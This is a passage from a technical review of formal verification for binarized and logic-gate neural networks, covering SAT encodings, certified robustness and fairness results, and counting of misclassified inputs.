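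Some of the loss of accuracy may be due to greater robustness rather than the penalty itself, since more robust networks are often less accurate on unaltered images. Adversarial training had largely failed without the penalty, and the network withstood the standard attack on only 15.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 27.1% under the weakest penalty. In large CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training, the penalty cut the mean time from 300 seconds to 1.4 and lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 63.2%. This 4-point loss is probably a better estimate of how much low thresholds alone reduce accuracy.

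### Attacks that miss counterexamples

Adversarial training uses an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the error while staying within the permitted range. In a binarized network, PGD needs a substitute for the sign function's gradient, just as training does. Jia and Rinard found that the usual substitute makes the attack too weak. On one large CIFAR-10 network, 22.8% of test images survived PGD, but the solver proved only 11.1% robust. The solver settled every query, so the other images that survived had counterexamples that PGD missed.

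Instead of cutting the gradient off at sums of −1 and 1, Jia and Rinard multiplied it by

1 − tanh²(αr)

where r is the sum before the sign. With α = 1, a gradient of 0.2 at a neuron whose sum is 1.7 continues back as 0.025 instead of vanishing. At the start of each pass through the training data, their program chose the α that made the attack most successful.

The smooth substitute with α fixed at 1 raised certified accuracy to 14.7%, and adjusting α raised it to 20.1%. In the last ten passes, training also used counterexamples that the solver found where PGD had failed, which raised certified accuracy to 22.6%. Overall, certified accuracy doubled, while ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 35.4% to 35.0%.

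### Comparison with full-precision networks

Jia and Rinard compared their networks with full-precision networks of the same shape. Xiao and colleagues had trained the full-precision networks for fast verification and checked them with an exact MILP verifier. Total time includes building the formula, and each query had a 120-second limit on solving time. "B" stands for binarized and "F" for full-precision.

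| Images and largest change | Network | Total time, B | Total time, F | Certified accuracy, B | Certified accuracy, F | Accuracy, B | Accuracy, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 0.016 s | 5.5 s | 89.3% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 0.112 s | 157 s | 91.7% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 0.015 s | 7.1 s | 66.4% | 80.7% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
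| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 0.118 s | 204 s | 77.6% | 59.6% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 0.027 s | 66 s | 26.1% | 45.9% | 46.6% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 0.175 s | 366 s | 30.5% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 0.033 s | 61 s | 18.9% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 0.178 s | 422 s | 22.6% | 19.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |

Verification was between 338 and 2,441 times faster for the binarized networks, and no query timed out. Both verifiers spent most of their time building the formula. The MILP verifier must compute bounds on the hidden neurons for every image, which took 402 of the 422 seconds in the last row. The SAT encoding needs only one pass through the weights, and a verifier could reuse most of it for other images. The solving times alone differ by a factor of 109 to 15,897.

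The times for the full-precision networks come from Xiao and colleagues' paper, so they were measured on different hardware, and those for the large networks cover only the first 1,000 test images. These differences make the ratios imprecise, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundred times.

Jia and Rinard describe the certified accuracy of binarized and full-precision networks as comparable in most cases, which seems generous. The binarized networks did worse in six of the eight rows, by almost 20 percentage points in one. In the two rows where they did better, the MILP verifier for the full-precision networks timed out on 24.1% and 5.4% of the images, and timeouts count as not proved. If the full-precision networks were in fact robust on most of those images, they would lead in every row. Faster verification produced more proofs for the binarized networks in those two rows,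 but this does not show that they were more robust.

The difference in ordinary accuracy was at most 3 percentage points on digits and about 14 on CIFAR-10 at the smaller perturbation. At the larger perturbation it was only 3 to 8 points, because the full-precision networks had also lost much of their accuracy.

### Size as a guide to difficulty

Jia and Rinard's experiments show separately how much the solver and the training sped up verification. On the same network, a solver that handled counts natively was typically tens to thousands of times faster than unmodified MiniSat. With the solver fixed, changes to training made verification up to several hundred thousand times faster. These changes helped several kinds of solver, so they had made the networks themselves easier to verify. On the small CIFAR-10 network, BinMask cut unmodified MiniSat's mean time from 327 seconds to 4. On a large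 one, MiniSat ran out of memory without the threshold penalty and took 0.22 seconds with it.

The number of weights is a poor predictor of solving time. A digit network with 166,000 weights took 756 seconds per query, while another with about 2 million took 0.005 seconds, even though it was tested with larger perturbations. Counting only non-zero weights does not help much, since two versions of the small network had nearly the same number of them but differed in mean solving time by a factor of several hundred thousand. The number of inputs each neuron counts and the height of its threshold were better predictors, although no one has turned them into a formula for solving time.

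The solver was also faster on networks trained to withstand larger perturbations. When it checked perturbations of 0.3 on the small digit network, it took 0.07 seconds for the version trained on perturbations up to 0.1 and 0.0006 seconds for the version trained on perturbations up to 0.3. For the large network, the times were 0.13 and 0.004 seconds. Jia and Rinard suggest that a robust network reacts less to changes in its input, so the solver can learn simpler clauses. Their stronger adversarial training also tended to produce sparser weights, and the experiment does not separate the effect of robustness from that of sparsity.

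The networks that are easy to verify may be easy because they compute simpler functions. In the small digit network with BinMask, a first-layer neuron has only one or two inputs on average, so most can do little more than pass on or combine a couple of pixels, which is enough to recognize digits. The large network reached 67% to 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Jia and Rinard trained it without attacks or the threshold penalty, but the versions they verified in the final comparison reached 35% to 47%. It is an open question whether a network for a harder task could have so few inputs per neuron and such low thresholds and still be useful.

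The experiments also don't show how the methods would perform on networks much larger than 48,000 neurons, or on tasks other than classifying small images. Nearly all of the queries concern local robustness. One exception is Jia and Rinard's test of two digit classifiers used as a pair, which rejects an image when the two disagree. A successful attack must make both networks give the same wrong answer, a condition that is simple to express in logic. At a perturbation of 0.3, attacks succeeded on 17.2% of images, compared with 22.4% for the better network alone. The pair's accuracy was 93.3%, lower than that of either network, and a query took 0.003 seconds. The result is encouraging for other properties that involve several networks, but the test still covered only small pixel changes to images of digits.

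### Work since 2020

Later work on binarized networks has often pursued goals other than handling larger networks. The solver in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS on 960 robustness queries, but its main purpose was to produce proofs that other programs can check. Kim and Luedtke used standard training, with no special steps to make verification easier. Their largest network has the same layer sizes as the 2020 network that was unsolvable without sparsity, and their integer program could verify it only for small perturbations, with up to an hour per query. Jia and Rinard's queries took milliseconds. The two results are not directly comparable because the perturbation limits differ, but the contrast again suggests how much verification time depends on training.

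Another line of work uses Ising machines, hardware that searches for low values of a quadratic expression in many two-valued variables. In *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026) showed how to turn a robustness query into such an expression. Each violated constraint adds a penalty, so if a counterexample exists, the lowest value corresponds to one. They demonstrated the method on black-and-white MNIST digits, using software solvers.

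Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, designed a memory chip for this search. The chip goes through the variables one at a time and flips each one if this lowers the expression. A reduced supply voltage makes the stored numbers unreliable at first, and this noise helps the search escape poor solutions. The final state may still violate some constraints, but it contains a candidate perturbation, which an ordinary run of the network can test. If the class changes, the perturbation is a genuine counterexample. The method cannot prove robustness, because the search can miss a counterexample that exists.

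Vadlamani and colleagues project that the chip would converge 178 times faster than a conventional processor and be 1,538 times more power-efficient. Its 9.1 megabits of memory hold about 1.1 million coefficients of 8 bits each. If the chip stores a coefficient for every pair of variables, it can hold an expression with roughly a thousand variables. The SAT formulas of 2017 averaged 1.4 million variables.

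## Experiments on networks made of logic gates

Jia and Rinard's digit networks became easy to verify once most first-layer neurons had only one or two inputs. A logic-gate network is that sparse by design, because each unit applies a Boolean gate, such as AND or XOR, to exactly two bits. The network has no weights and counts bits only when it computes the class scores.

### How a unit becomes a gate

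*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced the training method that most later work builds on. Each unit takes its inputs from two outputs of the previous layer, chosen at random before training. These connections stay fixed, and training selects only which gate the unit becomes. Two bits have four combinations and a gate assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) sorts them into four versions of AND, four of OR, two of XOR, four that pass on one input or its negation, and two constants.

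A choice among 16 gates has no gradient, so the method replaces it with a continuous version during training. Inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, which the gates treat as probabilities. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each unit then outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates,

p₁g₁(a, b) + p₂g₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆g₁₆(a, b)

The shares p add up to 1. A softmax function computes them from 16 trainable numbers w:

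pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / (e^(w₁) + … + e^(w₁₆))

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.8. Then AND gives 0.72, OR gives 0.98 and XOR gives 0.26. A unit that is 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR outputs 0.726. If a lower output would reduce the network's error, training moves some of OR's share to XOR.

When training ends, each unit keeps only its most likely gate, which would be AND in this example. This step, called hardening, leaves an ordinary digital circuit. The output gates are divided equally among the classes, and a class's score is the number of its gates that output 1. With 1,000 output gates and ten classes, each score is between 0 and 100.

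A digit classifier of this kind with 48,000 gates reached 97.7% accuracy on MNIST and processed more than a million images per second on one processor core. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder, a network with 5.12 million gates reached only 62.1%.

### From gates to clauses

An AND gate with inputs a and b and output y takes three clauses:

(¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ y) ∧ (a ∨ ¬y) ∧ (b ∨ ¬y)

The first clause makes y true when both inputs are true, and the other two make y false when either input is false. The other versions of AND and the four versions of OR also take three clauses. XOR takes four, one for each combination of inputs:

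(a ∨ b ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬y) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b ∨ y) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ y)

A gate that copies one of its inputs needs two clauses, and a gate with a constant output needs one. No gate needs more than four clauses or any extra variables, however wide the layer is.

By contrast, a binarized neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold near 50 takes about 20,000 clauses and 5,000 extra variables with the sequential counter that Narodytska and colleagues used. But the neuron also computes far more than a single gate does. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) estimates that converting a large binarized network into a circuit takes about eight gates per weight. At that rate, the 100-input neuron would become about 800 gates with at most four clauses each, or 3,200 in total. The formulas for logic-gate networks are therefore small mainly because the networks have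 so few connections.

Counting is needed again at the output layer, where the formula has to compare class scores. This layer has a large effect on solving time.

### Properties of every pair of inputs

A proof of local robustness covers the surroundings of one chosen input. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, instead used a SAT solver to prove properties that hold for every pair of similar inputs. The general form is

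for all x and x′: if x and x′ are similar and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

Here conf(x) is the network's confidence, defined as the winning class's share of all the 1s in the output layer. If one class scores 96 and the other 24, the confidence is 96/120 = 0.8. The user sets the threshold κ.

In global robustness, two inputs are similar if they agree on every categorical feature and each numerical feature differs by at most ε steps. Global fairness uses the same definition, except that the inputs must differ in the sensitive attributes, such as gender or ethnicity. Kresse and colleagues set ε to 0 for fairness, so the two inputs describe people who differ only in the sensitive attributes.

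Global robustness needs the confidence threshold because almost every useful classifier has a decision boundary somewhere. If changing a person's age can change the prediction, then some two neighbouring age groups get different predictions, and without a threshold that one pair would violate the property. The threshold means the prediction can change between neighbours as long as the network isn't very confident about either of them. A network that ignores gender, however, satisfies the fairness property at any threshold.

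To check a property, Kresse and colleagues put two copies of the network into one formula, one for x and one for x′. They encode numerical features with thermometer codes, so short clauses can limit how much each feature differs between x and x′. For ε = 1, for example, if the third bit of a feature is 1 in x, the second bit must be 1 in x′, and the same holds with the two inputs swapped. Each categorical feature has exactly one bit equal to 1.

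Sorting networks then order the output bits, which makes the scores easy to compare and simplifies the confidence condition. If κ is 0.75 and the output layer contains 120 ones, some class must have at least 91. For two classes, A and B, this is a single clause: the total is below 120, or A has at least 91, or B has at least 91. The formula contains one such clause for every possible total and also requires the two copies to predict different classes. If the solver finds no solution, the property holds for every pair of inputs the encoding allows, including combinations of features that no real person has.

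### Tests on personal data

Kresse and colleagues used five datasets common in fairness research. The features describe people, and the classes are outcomes such as income brackets.

| Dataset | Records | Categorical features | Numerical features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Adult | 46,033 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Law School | 21,982 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| COMPAS | 60,798 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
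| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

They divided each numerical feature into at most 20 buckets, or 5 for German Credit. Every network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, so the largest had 900 gates. They trained five networks of each size on each dataset. They used the SAT solver Kissat with an eight-hour limit, and used binary search to look for the lowest confidence threshold, to within 0.05, at which the property held for each network.

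For fairness with respect to gender and ethnicity, the search finished for every network on four of the datasets. On German Credit, it finished for the networks with 50 or 100 gates per layer, but for only one larger network, which had 150 gates per layer and was checked for gender. Each query took less than 10 seconds for one COMPAS network with 300 gates per layer and one German Credit network with 50. As in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on binarized networks, solving time rose as the threshold approached the point where the answer changed.

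The German Credit network with 50 gates per layer was fair with respect to age at any confidence. In the other fairness tests on these two networks, the property held only above a confidence threshold, which also proves some unfairness below it. If the search settles on a threshold of 0.8, no prediction with higher confidence depends on the sensitive attribute, but slightly below 0.8 the solver has found two people who differ only in that attribute and get different predictions. The property does not cover other features that may correlate with gender or ethnicity.

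If a threshold is so high that no input reaches it, the property holds but guarantees nothing. Kresse and colleagues checked for this by asking the solver for an input that reaches the threshold. The solver found such inputs for the fairness thresholds. In the robustness tests on Adult, however, no valid input reached the reported threshold when ε was 4 or 5, so those proofs guarantee nothing. With five income brackets, valid inputs could reach the threshold for at least some networks.

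The output layer had the largest effect on solving time. On Adult, when Kresse and colleagues enlarged the earlier layers and kept the output layer at 150 gates, the time rose only slightly. Enlarging the output layer raised it substantially. More output gates mean longer counts and more possible confidence values. Solving tended to be faster on datasets with more classes, probably because each class had fewer output gates and confidence took coarser values. Enlarging the output layer also improved accuracy more on Adult, where the network with 300 output gates reached 83.4%, compared with 82.6% for the one with 300 gates in each earlier layer and 150 in the last.

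Solving could take hours even though the formulas were small. A network with 200 gates per layer has 600 gates, so two copies need at most 4,800 clauses, plus the sorting networks and the conditions on the inputs. On German Credit, verifying networks of this size exceeded the eight-hour limit. Narodytska and colleagues' 2017 formulas were far larger, yet their solver usually finished within minutes. But those queries allowed only small changes to one image, whereas a global property is not limited to inputs near a given example.

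### How much the global proofs add

The closest point of comparison for Kresse and colleagues' work is SMT-based tools for full-precision networks. Athavale and colleagues used one in 2024 to verify similar properties and reported that most queries took less than a minute. Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce those times, and some of their runs of the tool took minutes, so they left out a direct comparison. The SMT method approximates the softmax in the network's output, which can produce false counterexamples. Even the smallest logic-gate networks were about as accurate as Athavale and colleagues' networks or better, except on COMPAS, where matching them took more than 100 gates per layer.

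A second tool, by Biswas and Rajan, checked fairness without a confidence threshold. In their experiments, it found counterexamples or timed out, and never proved a network fair. Fairness is harder to satisfy without the threshold, so the difference in results does not show that logic-gate networks are easier to verify. A better test would be to train binarized, full-precision and logic-gate networks on the same data and check all three for the same property.

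The datasets also have so few possible inputs that a solver may be unnecessary. Adult's three numerical features have at most 20 buckets each, which gives at most 8,000 combinations. If each of the four categorical features had ten values, there would be up to 80 million possible inputs. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues measured 5.1 nanoseconds per input for an Adult network with 1,280 gates. At that speed, one processor thread could classify all 80 million in under half a second, and a program could then compare the pairs. If each categorical feature in German Credit had four values, there would be about 10 billion inputs, and classifying them at the same speed would take about a minute.

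The tasks do not need large networks either. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, matched the logic-gate network's 84.8% accuracy on the Adult data in the 2022 tests, although those tests prepared the data differently. The encoding would be more valuable for inputs with too many bits to enumerate, such as images. Kresse and colleagues name complex image classification and controllers for physical systems as future work.

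### Truth-table networks

Another way to obtain a Boolean network is to train small blocks with real-valued weights and convert each one into a table. In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues used blocks that read at most 16 bits and output one bit. Each block has two small convolutional layers with a nonlinear function between them. After training, a program runs the block on every possible input (at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases) in less than a millisecond. The resulting table replaces the block exactly, and a standard algorithm converts the table into clauses.

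The paper gives the example of a block with four input bits and 20 real-valued weights. Its truth table shows that it outputs 1 only when the first three bits are 0 and the last is 1. Five clauses encode this rule. Four require the inputs to have these values when the output is 1, and the fifth requires the output to be 1 when the inputs have these values. The solver uses these clauses instead of the weights. Rounding errors inside the block don't matter if the finished network looks up the block's outputs in the table.

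Benamira and colleagues tested the local robustness of truth-table networks whose blocks read nine bits. They used the same input rounding and training setup as Jia and Rinard. Below, "T" marks the truth-table networks and "B" marks Jia and Rinard's binarized networks.

| Images and largest change | Certified accuracy, T | Certified accuracy, B | Accuracy, T | Accuracy, B | Time, T | Time, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
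| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.1% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 0.012 s | 0.112 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.2% | 77.6% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 0.065 s | 0.118 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 32.3% | 30.5% | 49.2% | 47.4% | 0.06 s | 0.175 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.1% | 22.6% | 31.1% | 35.0% | 0.04 s | 0.178 s |

The truth-table networks did slightly better at small perturbations but worse at large ones, where the gap on MNIST was 11 percentage points. Neither method had any timeouts. Jia and Rinard needed their own solver to get good times, while Benamira and colleagues got them with existing solvers. They tried nine on MNIST with a perturbation of 0.3, and the slowest averaged 0.0033 seconds. The fastest was MiniCard, which handles cardinality constraints natively and averaged 0.0008 seconds.

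Benamira and colleagues also report average verification times of 0.06 seconds on MNIST and 0.14 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 96 and 175 seconds for α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier for full-precision networks. α-β-CROWN was run on different networks, so the differences in time reflect both the network and the solver.

The verified truth-table networks were less accurate than the best unverified ones. On CIFAR-10, the networks in the robustness tests reached 31% to 49% accuracy, while a network equivalent to 189 million gates reached 70.8%, and one with a real-valued first layer and 1.2 billion gates reached 84.6%. Training for robustness probably explains some of this gap. On ImageNet, a network with blocks of 16 bits and a real-valued first layer reached 41.6%.

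### Larger gate networks

Random wiring makes it hard for a logic-gate network to recognize local patterns in images. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues therefore arranged the gates in small trees and slid each tree across the image, as in a convolutional layer. A tree of three gates computes

g₃(g₁(a₁, a₂), g₂(a₃, a₄))

The new networks also start training from different values. With random starting values, each unit is a mixture of many gates, so its output is close to 0.5 and its gradient shrinks to between a tenth and a fifth of its size at every gate. The new networks instead start with about 90% of each unit's weight on the gate that passes on its first input. Without this change, one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 76.2%.

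The largest network reached 86.3% on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. Another reached 71.0% with 3.1 million gates, while the truth-table network needed more than fifty times as many for almost the same accuracy. Later work includes *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), and *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) lists extensions to regression and time series. Two-input gates can in principle compute any Boolean function, and *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) proves that a related kind of trainable circuit can also do so if it has enough gates. The theorem does not establish how many gates a practical task needs, or whether a solver could verify the resulting circuit.

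### The accuracy lost in hardening

Hardening changes the function the network computes. On MNIST, this lowered the 2022 networks' accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, because most units had already settled on one gate. The loss can be larger on harder tasks. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with 12 layers of 256,000 gates and reported a loss of about 3%. Almost half of its gates, mostly in the early layers, had not settled on a function, and deeper networks lost more accuracy.

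Their remedy is to harden the network temporarily at every training step. They use random noise to pick one gate for each unit, favoring likelier gates, and compute the network's output with those gates. They still compute the gradient from the smooth mixture, which makes the method a variant of the straight-through estimator. This removed 98% of the loss, left no gates unsettled and made training 4.5 times faster.

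Hardening can cause large errors even when every unit has nearly settled on one gate. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves this with an example in which many units contribute to one sum. Suppose the best value for the sum is 10, and each of 1,000 units is 99% "always 0" and 1% "always 1". The mixtures add up to exactly 10. But every unit's most likely gate is "always 0", so hardening reduces the sum to 0. Setting ten units to "always 1" would have kept the sum at 10. In Gerlach's CIFAR-10 experiments, fixing gates during training usually gave better results than hardening them all at the end. For one small convolutional network, the best such method raised accuracy from 64.6% to 66.4%.

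As with binarized networks, a proof applies only to the finished network, which here is the hardened circuit. Nobody appears to have published proofs for the large convolutional gate networks, although some of the formulas would not be unusually large. The 2024 digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy has 566,000 gates, which would take at most about 2.3 million clauses, not counting those for the class comparison. That is less than half the average size of the 2017 formulas for less accurate binarized networks. A local robustness query on this classifier would be a natural next experiment, though the German Credit results suggest that the number of clauses may not reliably predict its solving time.

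## Experiments that count bad inputs

A SAT solver stops at the first counterexample, so its result doesn't distinguish a network that fails on one permitted input from one that fails on a quarter of them. Trained networks usually have a counterexample. Yang and colleagues tested their solver on 960 robustness queries, and only 125 had none.

In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues compared two few-bit networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. For one patient, they let two measurements take any of 33 values each, which gave 1,089 possible inputs. Both networks failed the robustness check, but network A misclassified 12 of these inputs and network B misclassified 273. Over 11 such input sets, however, B was more robust, classifying an average of 95.4% of the inputs correctly, compared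 with 90.4% for A.

### Counts and probabilities

If S is the stated set of inputs and B is the set of inputs in S that violate the property, the quantity of interest is the fraction

|B| / |S|

where the bars stand for the number of members. This fraction equals the probability of failure only if every input in S is equally likely. In real use that is rarely true. Almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white images with 10 × 10 pixels look like static, and a scanner reading handwriting produces hardly any of them. The fraction can be lopsided even close to a single image. If up to five of 100 pixels may flip, about 95% of the permitted images have exactly five flips, so smaller changes barely affect the result. An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random either, and needs only one that works.

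### Counting with random XOR constraints

Exact counting is usually too slow, so most tools estimate the count. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduced the method behind most of the experiments below. The method randomly cuts down the set of solutions until a solver can list those that remain.

The program cuts down the set of solutions with XOR constraints. Each constraint requires that the number of true variables in a chosen group be odd, or that it be even. The program flips a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it in the group, then flips another to choose between odd and even. Any given solution has a 50% chance of satisfying the constraint, and whether it does is independent of whether any other given solution does. One constraint therefore keeps about half of the solutions, and m constraints keep about one in 2ᵐ.

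1. Ask the solver for solutions one at a time, forbidding each one once it is found. If the solutions run out before a preset limit, the count is exact and the procedure ends.
2. Otherwise, add random XOR constraints until fewer solutions than the limit remain.
3. Multiply the number of remaining solutions by 2ᵐ. If 20 constraints leave 50 solutions, the estimate is 50 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million.
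4. Repeat with new constraints and take the median of the estimates.

The two-clause 3-SAT formula from the discussion of complexity has six solutions: 000, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 111. The constraint "an odd number of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true" keeps 010, 100 and 111, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6, which is correct. The constraint "x₁ and x₂ differ" keeps four solutions and gives 8, while "x₁ and x₂ are equal" keeps two and gives 4. Of the 14 possible constraints that include at least one variable, eight give 6, three give 4 and three give 8, so the median of several rounds will probably be 6.

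The guarantee has two parameters. The tolerance ε limits the error, and the confidence parameter δ limits the chance of a larger one. If N is the true count and c is the estimate, then

N / (1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) · N

with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability concerns the program's coin flips, not the inputs the network will meet. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, give the limit in step 1 as

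9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)²

which is about 72 solutions for a tolerance of 0.8 and about 1,300 for 0.1. Higher confidence costs less, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The XOR constraints are awkward for a SAT solver. With 100 input bits, each constraint contains about 50 variables, and writing it as clauses would take about 2⁴⁹ of them unless extra variables are added. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) notes that such constraints are also fundamentally hard for resolution, the kind of reasoning behind clause learning. The solver inside the counter therefore treats them as linear equations and solves them by elimination.

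### Adversarial images, Trojans and fairness

Baluta, Shen and colleagues applied this method to binarized networks in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (2019). They had to make sure each bad input was counted only once. In their encoding of x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, for example, a helper variable can be true or false without affecting anything, so the single input that meets the condition appears as two solutions. Their tool, NPAQ, therefore counts only distinct settings of the input bits.

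The NPAQ experiments used 84 trained networks, with one to three hidden layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, and 1,056 formulas about them. With a tolerance of 0.8, a confidence parameter of 0.2 and a limit of 24 hours per formula, NPAQ finished 97.1% of the formulas.

The robustness queries used 30 digit images, shrunk to 10 × 10 one-bit pixels. The table gives the average share of altered images that each network misclassified.

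| Neurons in hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | Timeouts at 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% | 17 |

The most accurate network did worst at five flips, but that average probably covers only the 13 images whose queries finished. Baluta and colleagues report that adversarial training increased the number of bad inputs in 11 of 16 cases, but the guarantee is too loose to support this. With a tolerance of 0.8, estimates of two equal counts can differ by a factor of 1.8², or 3.24, and the largest increase was by a factor of 1.9.

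Testing every perturbed input would have answered these queries without a counter. There are only about 75 million ways to flip five of 100 pixels. Running the largest network on all of them would take about 60 billion XNOR-and-count steps on 64-bit words, which one processor core could probably finish in a minute or two. NPAQ ran for 24 hours on 26 of the robustness queries without a result.

Enumeration is impossible for the other two kinds of query. A Trojan is a flaw that an attacker plants during training so that the network outputs a chosen class whenever a certain trigger appears. The trigger fixed four pixels, which left 2⁹⁶ possible images. Baluta and colleagues counted how many of these the network assigned to the attacker's class, and compared that share with the attack's success rate on test images carrying the trigger. In one network, the attack worked on 77.7% of the test images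 but on only about 0.2% of all images with the trigger. They saved each of 20 networks at three points in training, and for only half of the networks, the two measures agreed on the version in which the attack worked best. The test images are the better guide to an attack on real handwriting, because almost all the images in the count look like static.

The fairness queries used the Adult income data, with 66 input bits. Each formula again contained two copies of a network, which received the same person with one attribute changed. On average, the change altered the prediction for about 19% of all possible people. In the network with one hidden layer, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.1% and lowered it for 2.1%, a difference too large for the tolerance to explain. In the largest network, it raised the prediction for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%, but these estimates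 are too close, given the tolerance, to show which effect was more common. Tightening the tolerance from 0.8 to 0.1 made three of the fairness queries take about 16 times as long but barely changed the estimates.

### A counter that keeps neurons whole

Yang and colleagues used the 960 robustness queries from this work as their benchmark. They built a counter on their solver, which supports neurons natively, and compared it with existing counters, allowing 5,000 seconds per query.

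| Counter | How it represents neurons | Result | Queries finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganak | Clauses | Exact | 424 |
| ApproxMC | Clauses | Estimate | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | Linear inequalities | Estimate | 816 |
| Yang and colleagues' counter | Whole neurons | Estimate | 868 |

The difference was much larger when the tools also had to produce and check certificates. Yang and colleagues' tools counted and certified 827 queries, while the earlier certified pipeline completed 41. The earlier counter finished 663, but most of its certificates were too large to check in time because they recorded a value for every extra variable in the clause encoding.

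Yang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.8 and a confidence parameter of 0.2. With these settings, the estimate for each query, taken separately, has at least an 80% chance of lying between five-ninths and nine-fifths of the true count. For a network with 900,000 bad inputs, that range is 500,000 to 1.62 million. A certificate confirms that the program followed the procedure for the coin flips it received, but unlucky flips can still put the estimate outside the range.

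Counting counterexamples also remained much harder than deciding whether one exists. Yang and colleagues' solver took at most 75 seconds to decide a query, while their counter had not finished 92 queries after 5,000 seconds.

### Exact counts from decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time and ends in "true" or "false". Branches that continue the same way merge, which can keep the diagram small. A program can count the inputs that lead to "true" by working backwards from the end. The neuron in the earlier example needs at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ to be true. If x₁ is true, at least one of the other two literals must be true, which happens in three of four cases. If x₁ is false, both must be true, which happens in one. The neuron therefore outputs 1 on four of its eight inputs.

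For a neuron with n literals and a threshold of k, the diagram needs k(n − k + 1) tests, or about 154,000 for 784 inputs and a threshold of 392. Combining the diagrams of many neurons is harder, because the result can grow exponentially.

In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compared this exact method with NPAQ, which estimates the counts, on 120 robustness queries. Their tool finished all 120, and NPAQ finished 115. The exact method was 5 to 1,340 times faster on average, depending on the network and distance. The exact counts showed that 89 of NPAQ's 115 estimates were within the promised range. NPAQ's guarantee implies an average of at least 92, so chance could explain the shortfall.

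The exact method did best on a network with 784 inputs but only 30 neurons in its first layer. It covered every way of flipping up to six pixels, about 3 × 10¹⁴ images, in an average of four minutes, and proved that eight of ten test images had no bad inputs in that range. It did poorly on wide layers. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, a query took nearly five hours at five flips, although enumerating the images would take less than a minute. Every query ran out of memory at six flips.

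Counting over all possible inputs was even harder. A network with 36 inputs took three hours, and one with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), parallel processing cut the 36-input case to under two minutes, but the 64-input case still timed out.

### When sampling is enough

The simplest way to estimate the fraction is to run the network on random inputs from S and see how often it fails. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) develops such a method, which works for a model of any design because it needs no access to the weights. The precision depends on the number of samples, not the size of S. About 6,000 random inputs are enough to estimate a share of 19% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This takes a fraction of a second for a small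 network and is far more precise than an estimate within a factor of 1.8. Even for the smallest share in the Trojan tests, 0.15%, 100,000 samples would give an estimate within about a sixth of the true value. Sampling would therefore have been the better choice for most of Baluta and colleagues' queries.

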